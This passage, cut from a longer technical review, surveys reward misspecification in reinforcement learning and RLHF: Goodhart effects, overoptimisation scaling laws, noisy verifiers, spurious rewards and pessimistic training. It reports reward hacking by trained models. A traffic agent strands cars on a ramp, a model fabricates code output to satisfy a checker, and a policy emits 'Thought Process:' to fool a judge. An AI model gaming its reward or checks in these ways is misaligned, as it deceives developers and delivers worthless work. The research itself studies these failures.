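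Real errors often depend on the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep the normal distributions but allow a covariance c between r and x. When a designer keeps only answers with proxy reward above a high threshold t, their average true reward approaches

t × (Var(r) + c) / (Var(r) + Var(x) + 2c).

They assume that r varies more than x, which makes this fraction positive. The correlation between proxy and true reward among the surviving answers still goes to zero, so the proxy becomes nearly useless for telling those answers apart. They call this benign because true reward keeps rising. If the error varies more than the true reward, the fraction can be negative. With Var(r) = 1, Var(x) = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −¼, and true reward falls from the first step because the base policy's covariance, Cov(r, r̂) = Var(r) + c, is already negative.

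Errors with heavy tails can remove the gain altogether. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a, as it does for power laws. When the proxy reward has such a tail under the base policy, Kwa and colleagues can build a policy that gains as much proxy reward as they like at a KL divergence close to zero. Choose a high threshold t and raise the combined probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward, since each of those answers scores more than t. The divergence is roughly

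(c/t) log(1/q),

where q is the base policy's own probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence vanishes as t rises.

For example, suppose the chance that the proxy reward exceeds x is x⁻³, with t = 1,000,000 and c = 10. The new policy gives an extreme answer once in 100,000 tries. Its average proxy reward rises by about 15, while its KL divergence is only 0.0003. If the chance were e⁻ˣ instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10. When the true reward is light-tailed, a divergence near zero leaves its average almost unchanged, so almost all of the gain in proxy reward is error. The construction shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed KL penalty would more probably increase both proxy reward and divergence, in which case true reward might still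 improve.

The contrast also holds without a penalty. Kwa and colleagues study keeping only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t, which is roughly what best-of-N does for large N. They prove two results for errors that are independent of the true reward.

| | Conditions | Average true reward as t grows |
|---|---|---|
| Very light-tailed error | The chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding t, goes to 0. True reward has a finite mean and no upper limit. | Grows without limit |
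| Heavy-tailed error | Two independent errors add up to more than t about twice as often as one error exceeds t. The tail of the true reward, multiplied by some power of t above 1, is still negligible beside the error's. | Returns to the base policy's average |

An answer that is better by 1 can pass the threshold t with an error smaller by 1. In the light-tailed case, the advantage of needing a smaller error grows without limit as t rises, so the answers that pass keep getting better. Normal errors meet this condition, but errors with an exponential tail don't, because the advantage stays constant.

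The proof for heavy tails divides the surviving answers by true reward. An answer of ordinary quality needs a huge error to survive, and because the error's tail is nearly flat at that size, a slightly better answer is barely more likely to survive. Extremely bad answers are too rare to matter, and extremely good ones are rarer than huge errors. A fairly high true reward and a fairly large error could also add up to t, but with heavy tails that is much less likely than a single extreme error. The survivors' true rewards therefore look like those of a random sample of the base policy's answers.

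Suppose true reward is normal with variance 1 and the proxy's error exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x above 1. Answers with proxy rewards above 10 then have an average true reward of about 0.31, and those above 100 average 0.03. If the error were instead normal with variance 1, the averages would be 5.1 and 50. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

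Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for answers whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero for the rest. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, yet the true reward of the highest-scoring answers goes to 0, because only mediocre answers can have large errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which the true reward averages 1 and can't be negative, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors occur mainly when the true reward is low. For one choice of the error's tail, the true reward averages 0.0001 among outcomes with a proxy score above 100. A somewhat lighter tail lowers that average to 0.000001, so a lighter tail doesn't prevent the problem when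 large errors accompany bad outcomes.

Kwa and colleagues' evidence of light tails comes from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, Starling's scores were approximately normal. A search for inputs that Starling overrates also found little to exploit. A model that produced the best of them 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. However, these tests measured the reward and not the error, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. A developer could rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but in some tasks that creates a new mismatch, as when a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid ruinous losses.

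### The geometry of sequential problems

In a task with many steps, a policy can't reweight outcomes freely, because the environment limits which situations it can reach. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of each entry multiplied by its reward. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these lists, and the environment's limits confine the possible occupancy measures to a solid with flat faces.

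A simple example shows the effect. Suppose a policy makes two separate yes-or-no decisions, described by a point (x, y) in a square. For each coordinate, 1 means always yes, −1 means always no and 0 means even odds. The proxy is 0.8x + 0.6y and the true reward is 0.8x − 0.6y. Training starts at even odds for both decisions and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
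|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the edge | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| Ends in the corner | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.20 |

The angle between the two rewards is 74°, less than a right angle, so true reward rises while the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction. At the edge, x can't grow any further, so only y can still change, and changing y to raise the proxy lowers the true reward. In larger problems the path bends at each of the many boundaries it hits, and after any bend, following it may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent, which makes a harmful bend more likely as training goes on.

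This leads to a rule for early stopping. If the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, a step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction could lower the true reward exactly when φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. The developer should therefore stop as soon as the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the steepest gain possible. In the square, sin 74° is 0.96 and the gain along the edge is 0.6, so the developer stops at the edge, with a true reward of 0.35. Because the gain never recovers later, no other point on the path has a better worst case. However, the rule can stop optimisation too early. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the edge would have lost 0.15.

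Karwowski and colleagues also bound the regret after stopping. If both rewards have length 1, the solid has diameter D and training has moved a distance ℓ, the bound is

regret ≤ D − ℓ cos θ.

No policy can earn more than D above the starting policy's true reward, and moving a distance ℓ in the proxy's direction gains ℓ cos θ of true reward, so the remaining regret is at most D − ℓ cos θ. The bound is stated for the whole path, but this argument covers only the stretch before the first boundary, because training no longer moves in the proxy's direction after that. The bound is also loose. At the edge of the square, it allows a regret of 2.48, while the actual regret is 1.05.

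To see how often the effect occurs, they ran value iteration, a standard planning method, in small grid worlds, cliff walks, trees and random environments. For each environment they drew two rewards at random, used one as the true reward and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This share depends on how the experiment sampled rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs with proxies that people design. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it lost on average about 10% of the true reward in random environments and 44% in cliff walks. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule also requires an estimate of θ, and its guarantee doesn't hold if a developer underestimates θ.

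### Sudden drops in more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic test in more realistic simulations. It used nine proxies across four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. The agents' networks differed in size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. With five of the proxies, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

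In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. It is rewarded for average speed, as a proxy for short commutes. Small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the ramp. This kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the highway never had to brake, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. A developer extrapolating from the small networks would have expected larger ones to keep improving.

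Other forms of capability could also lower true reward. In Riverraid, longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it. In a traffic task, finer control of acceleration lowered true reward and left proxy reward about the same. Greater capability did no harm under four of the proxies. One of these rewarded staying alive in Riverraid without shooting, and it did no harm because agents that survived longer also scored more points. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only if the patient's true goal is the cheapest treatment.

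Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 episodes, early in training and at the highest proxy reward. It was mostly positive at both points, even for proxies that led to large losses. A positive correlation offers little protection because the covariance identity describes a policy that shifts probability among outcomes it already produces. A larger network can find behaviour that a smaller one never showed, such as parking on the ramp.

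### Overoptimisation in language models

Most later work copies an experiment by Gao and colleagues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning. The models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old.

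With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, a divergence of d² = 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. Halving β doubles the peak reward but quadruples the divergence at the peak to 25, far more than sampling can reach in practice. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

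Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because its predicted reward eventually falls towards minus infinity, while a real reward model's scores have a minimum. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

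Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, as the theory of normal errors predicts. That theory also explains why gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, but not why it would fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their theorems. Gold reward would not have fallen if the errors were independent of true reward and as light-tailed as those they measured seem to be, so the answers that a proxy overrates most are probably worse than average.

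β fell as reward models got larger, smoothly enough to predict the peak for a given size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted all sizes. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size hardly beat chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons raised the gold reward considerably, but going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise it.

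Policy size had little effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence. This contrasts with the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues reported, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

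KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL penalty worked like early stopping in these runs and did not improve gold reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

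The setup doesn't measure how the gold model's scores differ from people's judgements. One of the test questions is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 samples, the one the proxy ranked highest was "A sponge", the right answer, with a gold score of 0.48. The top sample of 100 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The top sample of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the right answer's.

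Later experiments found similar curves with other models and methods. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits the results of these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

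Khalaf and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with a gold model trained on human preferences and proxies with only 44 million parameters. They trained the proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with 0% or 25% of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, gold reward rose and then fell as N increased, and for these their algorithm HedgeTune uses a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores to find the N at which the covariance is zero. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best choice was to use the base policy unchanged.

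They also ran a controlled test in which they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of its scores. From about N = 50, plain best-of-N got noticeably less true reward than a softer version that chooses among the N answers at random, favouring high scores. The softer version's true reward was about 10% higher when they tuned the strength of that preference.

The largest replication, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula, which also includes the amount of preference data, explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The formula held across model sizes and levels of label noise, for both best-of-N and policies that reweight answers by the exponential of proxy reward.

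## Does a more accurate reward always give a better policy?

The reward model that makes the fewest mistakes often doesn't give the best policy, because the usual way of training a policy is far more sensitive to some mistakes than to others. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, larger reward models trained on more comparisons did lead to better policies.

The usual way is policy gradient. The trainer samples answers from the current policy, makes those with above-average rewards more likely and makes the rest less likely. Suppose the policy has a separate number θ(y), called a logit, for each answer, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(θ(y)). Raising θ(y) slightly moves probability to y from all the other answers, which changes the expected proxy reward at the rate π(y)(r̂(y) − Ĵ(π)). Following the gradient therefore changes the logit at the speed

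dθ(y)/dt = π(y) (r̂(y) − Ĵ(π)).

The bracket is the answer's advantage. In the last section's exponential reweighting, an answer's growth depended only on its advantage. Here it also depends on the answer's current probability, so rare answers gain slowly. In the three-answer chatbot, the exploit has the largest advantage (0.498, against 0.298 for a good answer), but its logit initially grows at a rate of 0.005, compared with 0.146 for the good answer. By the time poor answers have fallen from 50% to 5%, exploits have also fallen, from 1% to 0.5%. The true reward is then 0.77, more than reweighting or best-of-N ever reached with this proxy. Exploits eventually take over, but that takes more than 200 times as long.

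### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use these dynamics to sort reward errors by their effect on training. Their theory simplifies training to a single prompt with a finite list of answers, exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and very small steps. It also assumes that each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. If the answers' feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the logits follow the equation above. Otherwise, an update to one answer's logit also changes the logits of answers with similar features.

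An error in an answer's proxy reward is usually benign if that reward stays below the base policy's average. The average never falls during this kind of training, so the answer's advantage stays negative. If the chatbot's proxy gave poor answers 0.4 instead of 0.2, they would still be below the average of 0.60 and lose probability. The exceptions are errors on the answer with the highest true reward and on answers whose features resemble those of highly rewarded answers.

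Errors on answers that the base policy rarely gives are also benign, at least for a while. Let Δ be the largest such error and B the length of the longest feature vector. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and training on the true reward give policies within ε of each other up to time T, if the base policy's total probability for the affected answers is at most

2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T)).

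The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of answers. With B = 1, each extra unit of training time divides the permitted probability by about 22,000, so the guarantee covers only short training runs.

Some errors in the reward even improve the trained policy. Suppose the base policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 20% and a bad answer 79%, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The table compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

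| Reward for the mediocre answer | Initial speed of the best answer's logit | Initial speed of the mediocre answer's logit | Time until the best answer reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.016 | 0.284 | about 11,000 |
| −1 (wrong) | 0.020 | −0.004 | about 40 |

With the correct reward, the mediocre answer gains probability so quickly that the best answer becomes less likely. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, training almost stops. The mediocre answer's advantage is close to zero because its reward is now close to the average, and the best answer is too rare for its advantage to affect the policy much.

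Shang and colleagues prove that this delay grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer. If the best answer's initial probability is p, escaping from the mediocre answer takes time of order p^(−14/13) or more, while training with the proxy that gives the mediocre answer the lowest reward takes time of order 1/p at most. These exponents are close, so the guaranteed ratio between the two times is much smaller than the one in the table. The result also assumes that the answers' features are perpendicular. If the features of the best and mediocre answers point in opposite directions, training may never reach the best answer, and if they are similar, the mediocre answer may not delay training.

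Reward hacking, in which a bad answer outscores the best one, is the familiar harmful error. The stalling result shows that a milder error can also do harm. If a proxy gives a mediocre reward to a bad but common answer, the policy can get stuck on that answer even though the proxy still ranks the best answer first.

Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave partial credit, with 0.5 for each instruction followed. The other was all-or-nothing, with 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some unequal cases,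 however, the model learned both instructions with partial credit but not with the all-or-nothing reward.

### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

A reward model can also slow training by giving all the likely answers nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues measure this by reward variance, the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times

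V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance under the base policy. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

A reward model can rank answers accurately and still give rewards with arbitrarily low variance. A second theorem, for policies with a separate logit for each answer, compares two reward models. The first ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives the likely ones nearly equal scores, and training with it can take arbitrarily long. The second ranks almost every pair wrong but scores one good answer far above the rest. Training with it raises the true reward in a time of order 1/p, where p is that answer's initial probability. The best reward model also depends on the policy,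 because a model that gives different scores to one policy's likely answers may give another policy's likely answers the same score.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, using a fixed reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order. Multiplying a reward by a constant changes its variance, so they put all the rewards on the same scale.

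| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of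 reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to raise the gold reward, so the negative correlation with accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general.

High variance isn't enough on its own either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise by as much. Accuracy also matters more in longer training runs, where overoptimisation can occur. For best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

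### Do benchmark scores predict results after training?

Developers usually choose reward models by their ranking accuracy on a benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, in which a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four on most tasks. They also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions on mathematics, coding, facts and other subjects, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with benchmark scores. But the scores were a poor guide to policy gradient training. In 17 runs with PPO, the weakest reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring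 models did badly because they started from a different version of the language model than the policy did. The policy started from Tulu 3, and reward models that started from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve it, although both versions derive from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts.

Later studies also found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of the resulting policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean better chat results, and that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. A reward model with 7 billion parameters pushed the policy towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept lengths much more stable. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Accuracy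 had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with results after RLHF, while a score that also checked the reasons reached 0.95 on one benchmark. However, the models' accuracies on that benchmark were all between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken almost any correlation with accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores match results from both best-of-N and PPO more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

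Shang and colleagues tried to use their theory to improve on ordinary accuracy as a metric. Their harm-aware accuracy ignores a ranking mistake if all the worse answers score below the policy's average proxy reward, since such answers rarely gain probability. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to answers that the policy often produces did not reliably help. To find out which reward model works best with a particular policy, a developer still has to try some of them in training.

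### Checkers that make random mistakes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), often used for mathematics and code, developers replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer against a key or runs unit tests. Checkers make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

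Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward of 1, and b the false-negative rate, the chance that a correct answer earns 0. If the policy is right with probability p, its average reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b).

Subtracting this average from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives the advantages:

correct answers: (1 − p)(1 − a − b)

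wrong answers: −p(1 − a − b)

With a perfect checker, these would be 1 − p and −p. The checker's errors therefore multiply the whole learning signal by 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. The index is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge. If a + b exceeds 1, the index is negative and training makes correct answers rarer.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the checker's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

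| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Youden's index | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of the index correctly predicted the direction of learning. False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same index, probably because of the training algorithm. Rad and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and divides their advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the model solves a prompt 12.8% of the time, a false-positive rate of 70% adds a lot of variation in reward that is unrelated to whether the answers are correct. In a very large group, the learning signal is then 23% of its strength with error-free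 rewards, compared with 52% for a false-negative rate of 70%. In groups of eight, as in this experiment, the figures are about 27% and 33%.

Rad and colleagues argue that any positive index eventually leads to the same final accuracy, so noise changes only the speed of training. Their runs were too short to confirm this, and the claim fails under their own theory when training includes a KL penalty. With the standard penalty of weight λ, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp((1 − a − b)/λ), where 1 − a − b is the index. If λ = 0.2 and the starting accuracy is 12.8%, a perfect checker leads to 96% accuracy and an index of 0.3 leads to only 40%, however long training lasts.

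Other experiments mostly confirm that moderate random noise does little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks. Average results stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training at up to 20% noise, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals include larger losses. But Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in a study where rewards were flipped for 30% of questions. The index was still 0.4, so the theory predicted only slower learning.

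### Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger

The calculation assumes that the error rates a and b stay fixed, but a real checker's error rates depend on the answers it sees, which change during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a perfect checker to which they added specific flaws.

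When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as a model trained with the perfect checker. False positives did more harm. The false-positive rate of a checker that accepted near misses reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy levelled off too low.

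Two other flawed checkers accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it but still reasoned mostly correctly, solving 64% of the sums, compared with 86% under the perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote code, made up the code's output and solved 0.6%. Gupta and Joshi summarise that the damage depended on the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the model used the trigger at the start. The same product sets how fast a logit changes. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, but collapse could follow even when the false-positive rate was low at the start of training.

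Judges in real use have similar flaws. In one study in the survey, a judge tended to accept answers that opened as if reasoning were about to follow. The policy trained against it came to output just "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about 1 billion parameters kept 91% and 106% of the possible gain in two runs with 10% of rewards flipped at random. The model kept only 30% and 16% when the checker looked only at the answer's format.

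Some systematic errors do not grow, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied ordinary unit tests that let some wrong programs through. The share of false positives did not rise during training in any of three model families, which is what the theory predicts when the index is clearly positive. In one run, though, nearly half of the reward that leaked through these tests went to programs with real bugs.

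### Why can random rewards raise test scores?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though a reward that ignores the answer has a Youden's index of zero and so should not improve the model. Random rewards often failed to help Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

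Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping can leave a net push in one direction. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so only the lower limit applies and the net push is upward. A token with probability 0.5 can hit both limits and gains almost nothing. Clipping therefore makes the model's already likely outputs more likely. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing out code without running it, and spurious rewards raised the frequency of this from 65% of answers to over 90%.

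Wu and colleagues argue that clipping mainly brings out memorised answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen's rate was zero on a benchmark released after the model. The researchers then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, with partial credit for close answers. Correct rewards improved its results steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. Some of the gain on MATH-500 also came from the test format, because the untrained model scored much higher without the chat template that the training runs used.

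*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. In response, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training data does not overlap with Qwen's, but the test could still be contaminated. Gupta and Joshi describe another explanation, that stronger models benefit more. The support for it is that models outside the Qwen family also gain, along with a calculation that the clipping effect is too small to matter.

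*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an early version of OLMo-2. The training prompts contained only an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens. The model's accuracy on held-out problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was sharply different. Memorised test problems can't easily explain these results. Neither the prompts nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so training must have brought out an ability the model already had. A developer who tests a new reward on a single model can easily wrongly credit the reward for this effect, so it makes sense to run the same training with random rewards for comparison.

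## How much of the loss can cautious training avoid?

A developer who can't correct a proxy can still choose how much to trust it. Pessimism means subtracting from each estimated reward the amount by which it might be too high, then maximising what remains. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four answers in which pessimism works and ordinary training fails.

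Each answer's reward is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights −1 and 0.1. Suppose raters compare answers 1 and 2 ten thousand times but answers 2 and 3 only once. Answer 2 is worse than answer 3 by a full point, yet under the Bradley–Terry model it has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives the first feature the largest weight the example allows, about 1.4. The deduction below is 4/√k, where k is the number of comparisons that tested the answer's least-tested feature. The 4 is illustrative.

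| Answer | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Deduction | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.5 | 4.0 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −2.6 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks answer 1 and loses one point. Collecting more comparisons of answers 1 and 2 leaves its expected regret near 0.27. The cautious policy picks the best answer, answer 4, even though raters never saw it. It can do this because comparing answers 1 and 2 measured the only feature that separates answer 4 from answer 3.

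The general argument uses the same three-part split of regret as before, with a cautious estimate L(π) in place of the proxy reward. If L(π) is never above the true reward J(π), overrating adds nothing to the regret of the policy that maximises L. That regret is therefore at most J(π★) − L(π★), which depends only on how uncertain the estimate is for the best policy. Under ordinary training, any overrating of the chosen policy also adds to the regret. For d features and n comparisons that cover the best policy well, Zhu and colleagues bound the cautious policy's regret by a constant times √(d/n), and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. If raters share a bias, L(π) can exceed J(π).

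### What the best algorithm can achieve

Often the proxy is already fixed, and the developer knows at most its mean squared error ε² under the base policy. Huang and colleagues asked what is the lowest regret that any algorithm can achieve in this setting by sampling answers from the base policy and reading their proxy rewards.

Cautious training can't always avoid the whole loss. In the three-answer chatbot example, an error of at most 0.01 is consistent with exploits being worth either 0 or 1, the score the proxy gives them. A policy that gives exploits with probability p and good answers otherwise loses 0.8p in the first case and 0.2(1 − p) in the second. The larger of these losses is smallest at p = 0.2, where both are 0.16. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, and any coverage coefficient C from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a problem on which the algorithm's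 regret is at least ¼√(Cε²) relative to a policy with that coverage.

A penalty on the coverage coefficient comes within a constant factor of this limit. The earlier limit on how much the proxy can overrate a policy π was √(C(π)ε²), and for any β > 0 this is at most

βC(π)/2 + ε²/(2β).

Up to a constant, then, Ĵ(π) − βC(π)/2 is a cautious estimate of true reward. Maximising it leads to a regret of at most

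√(C★ε²) + βC★/2 + ε²/(2β),

where C★ is the best policy's coverage coefficient. With β = ε/√C★, the bound is 2√(C★ε²). The penalty amounts to β times the chi-squared (χ²) divergence from the base policy, which Huang and colleagues define as (C(π) − 1)/2. The resulting policy gives each answer the probability

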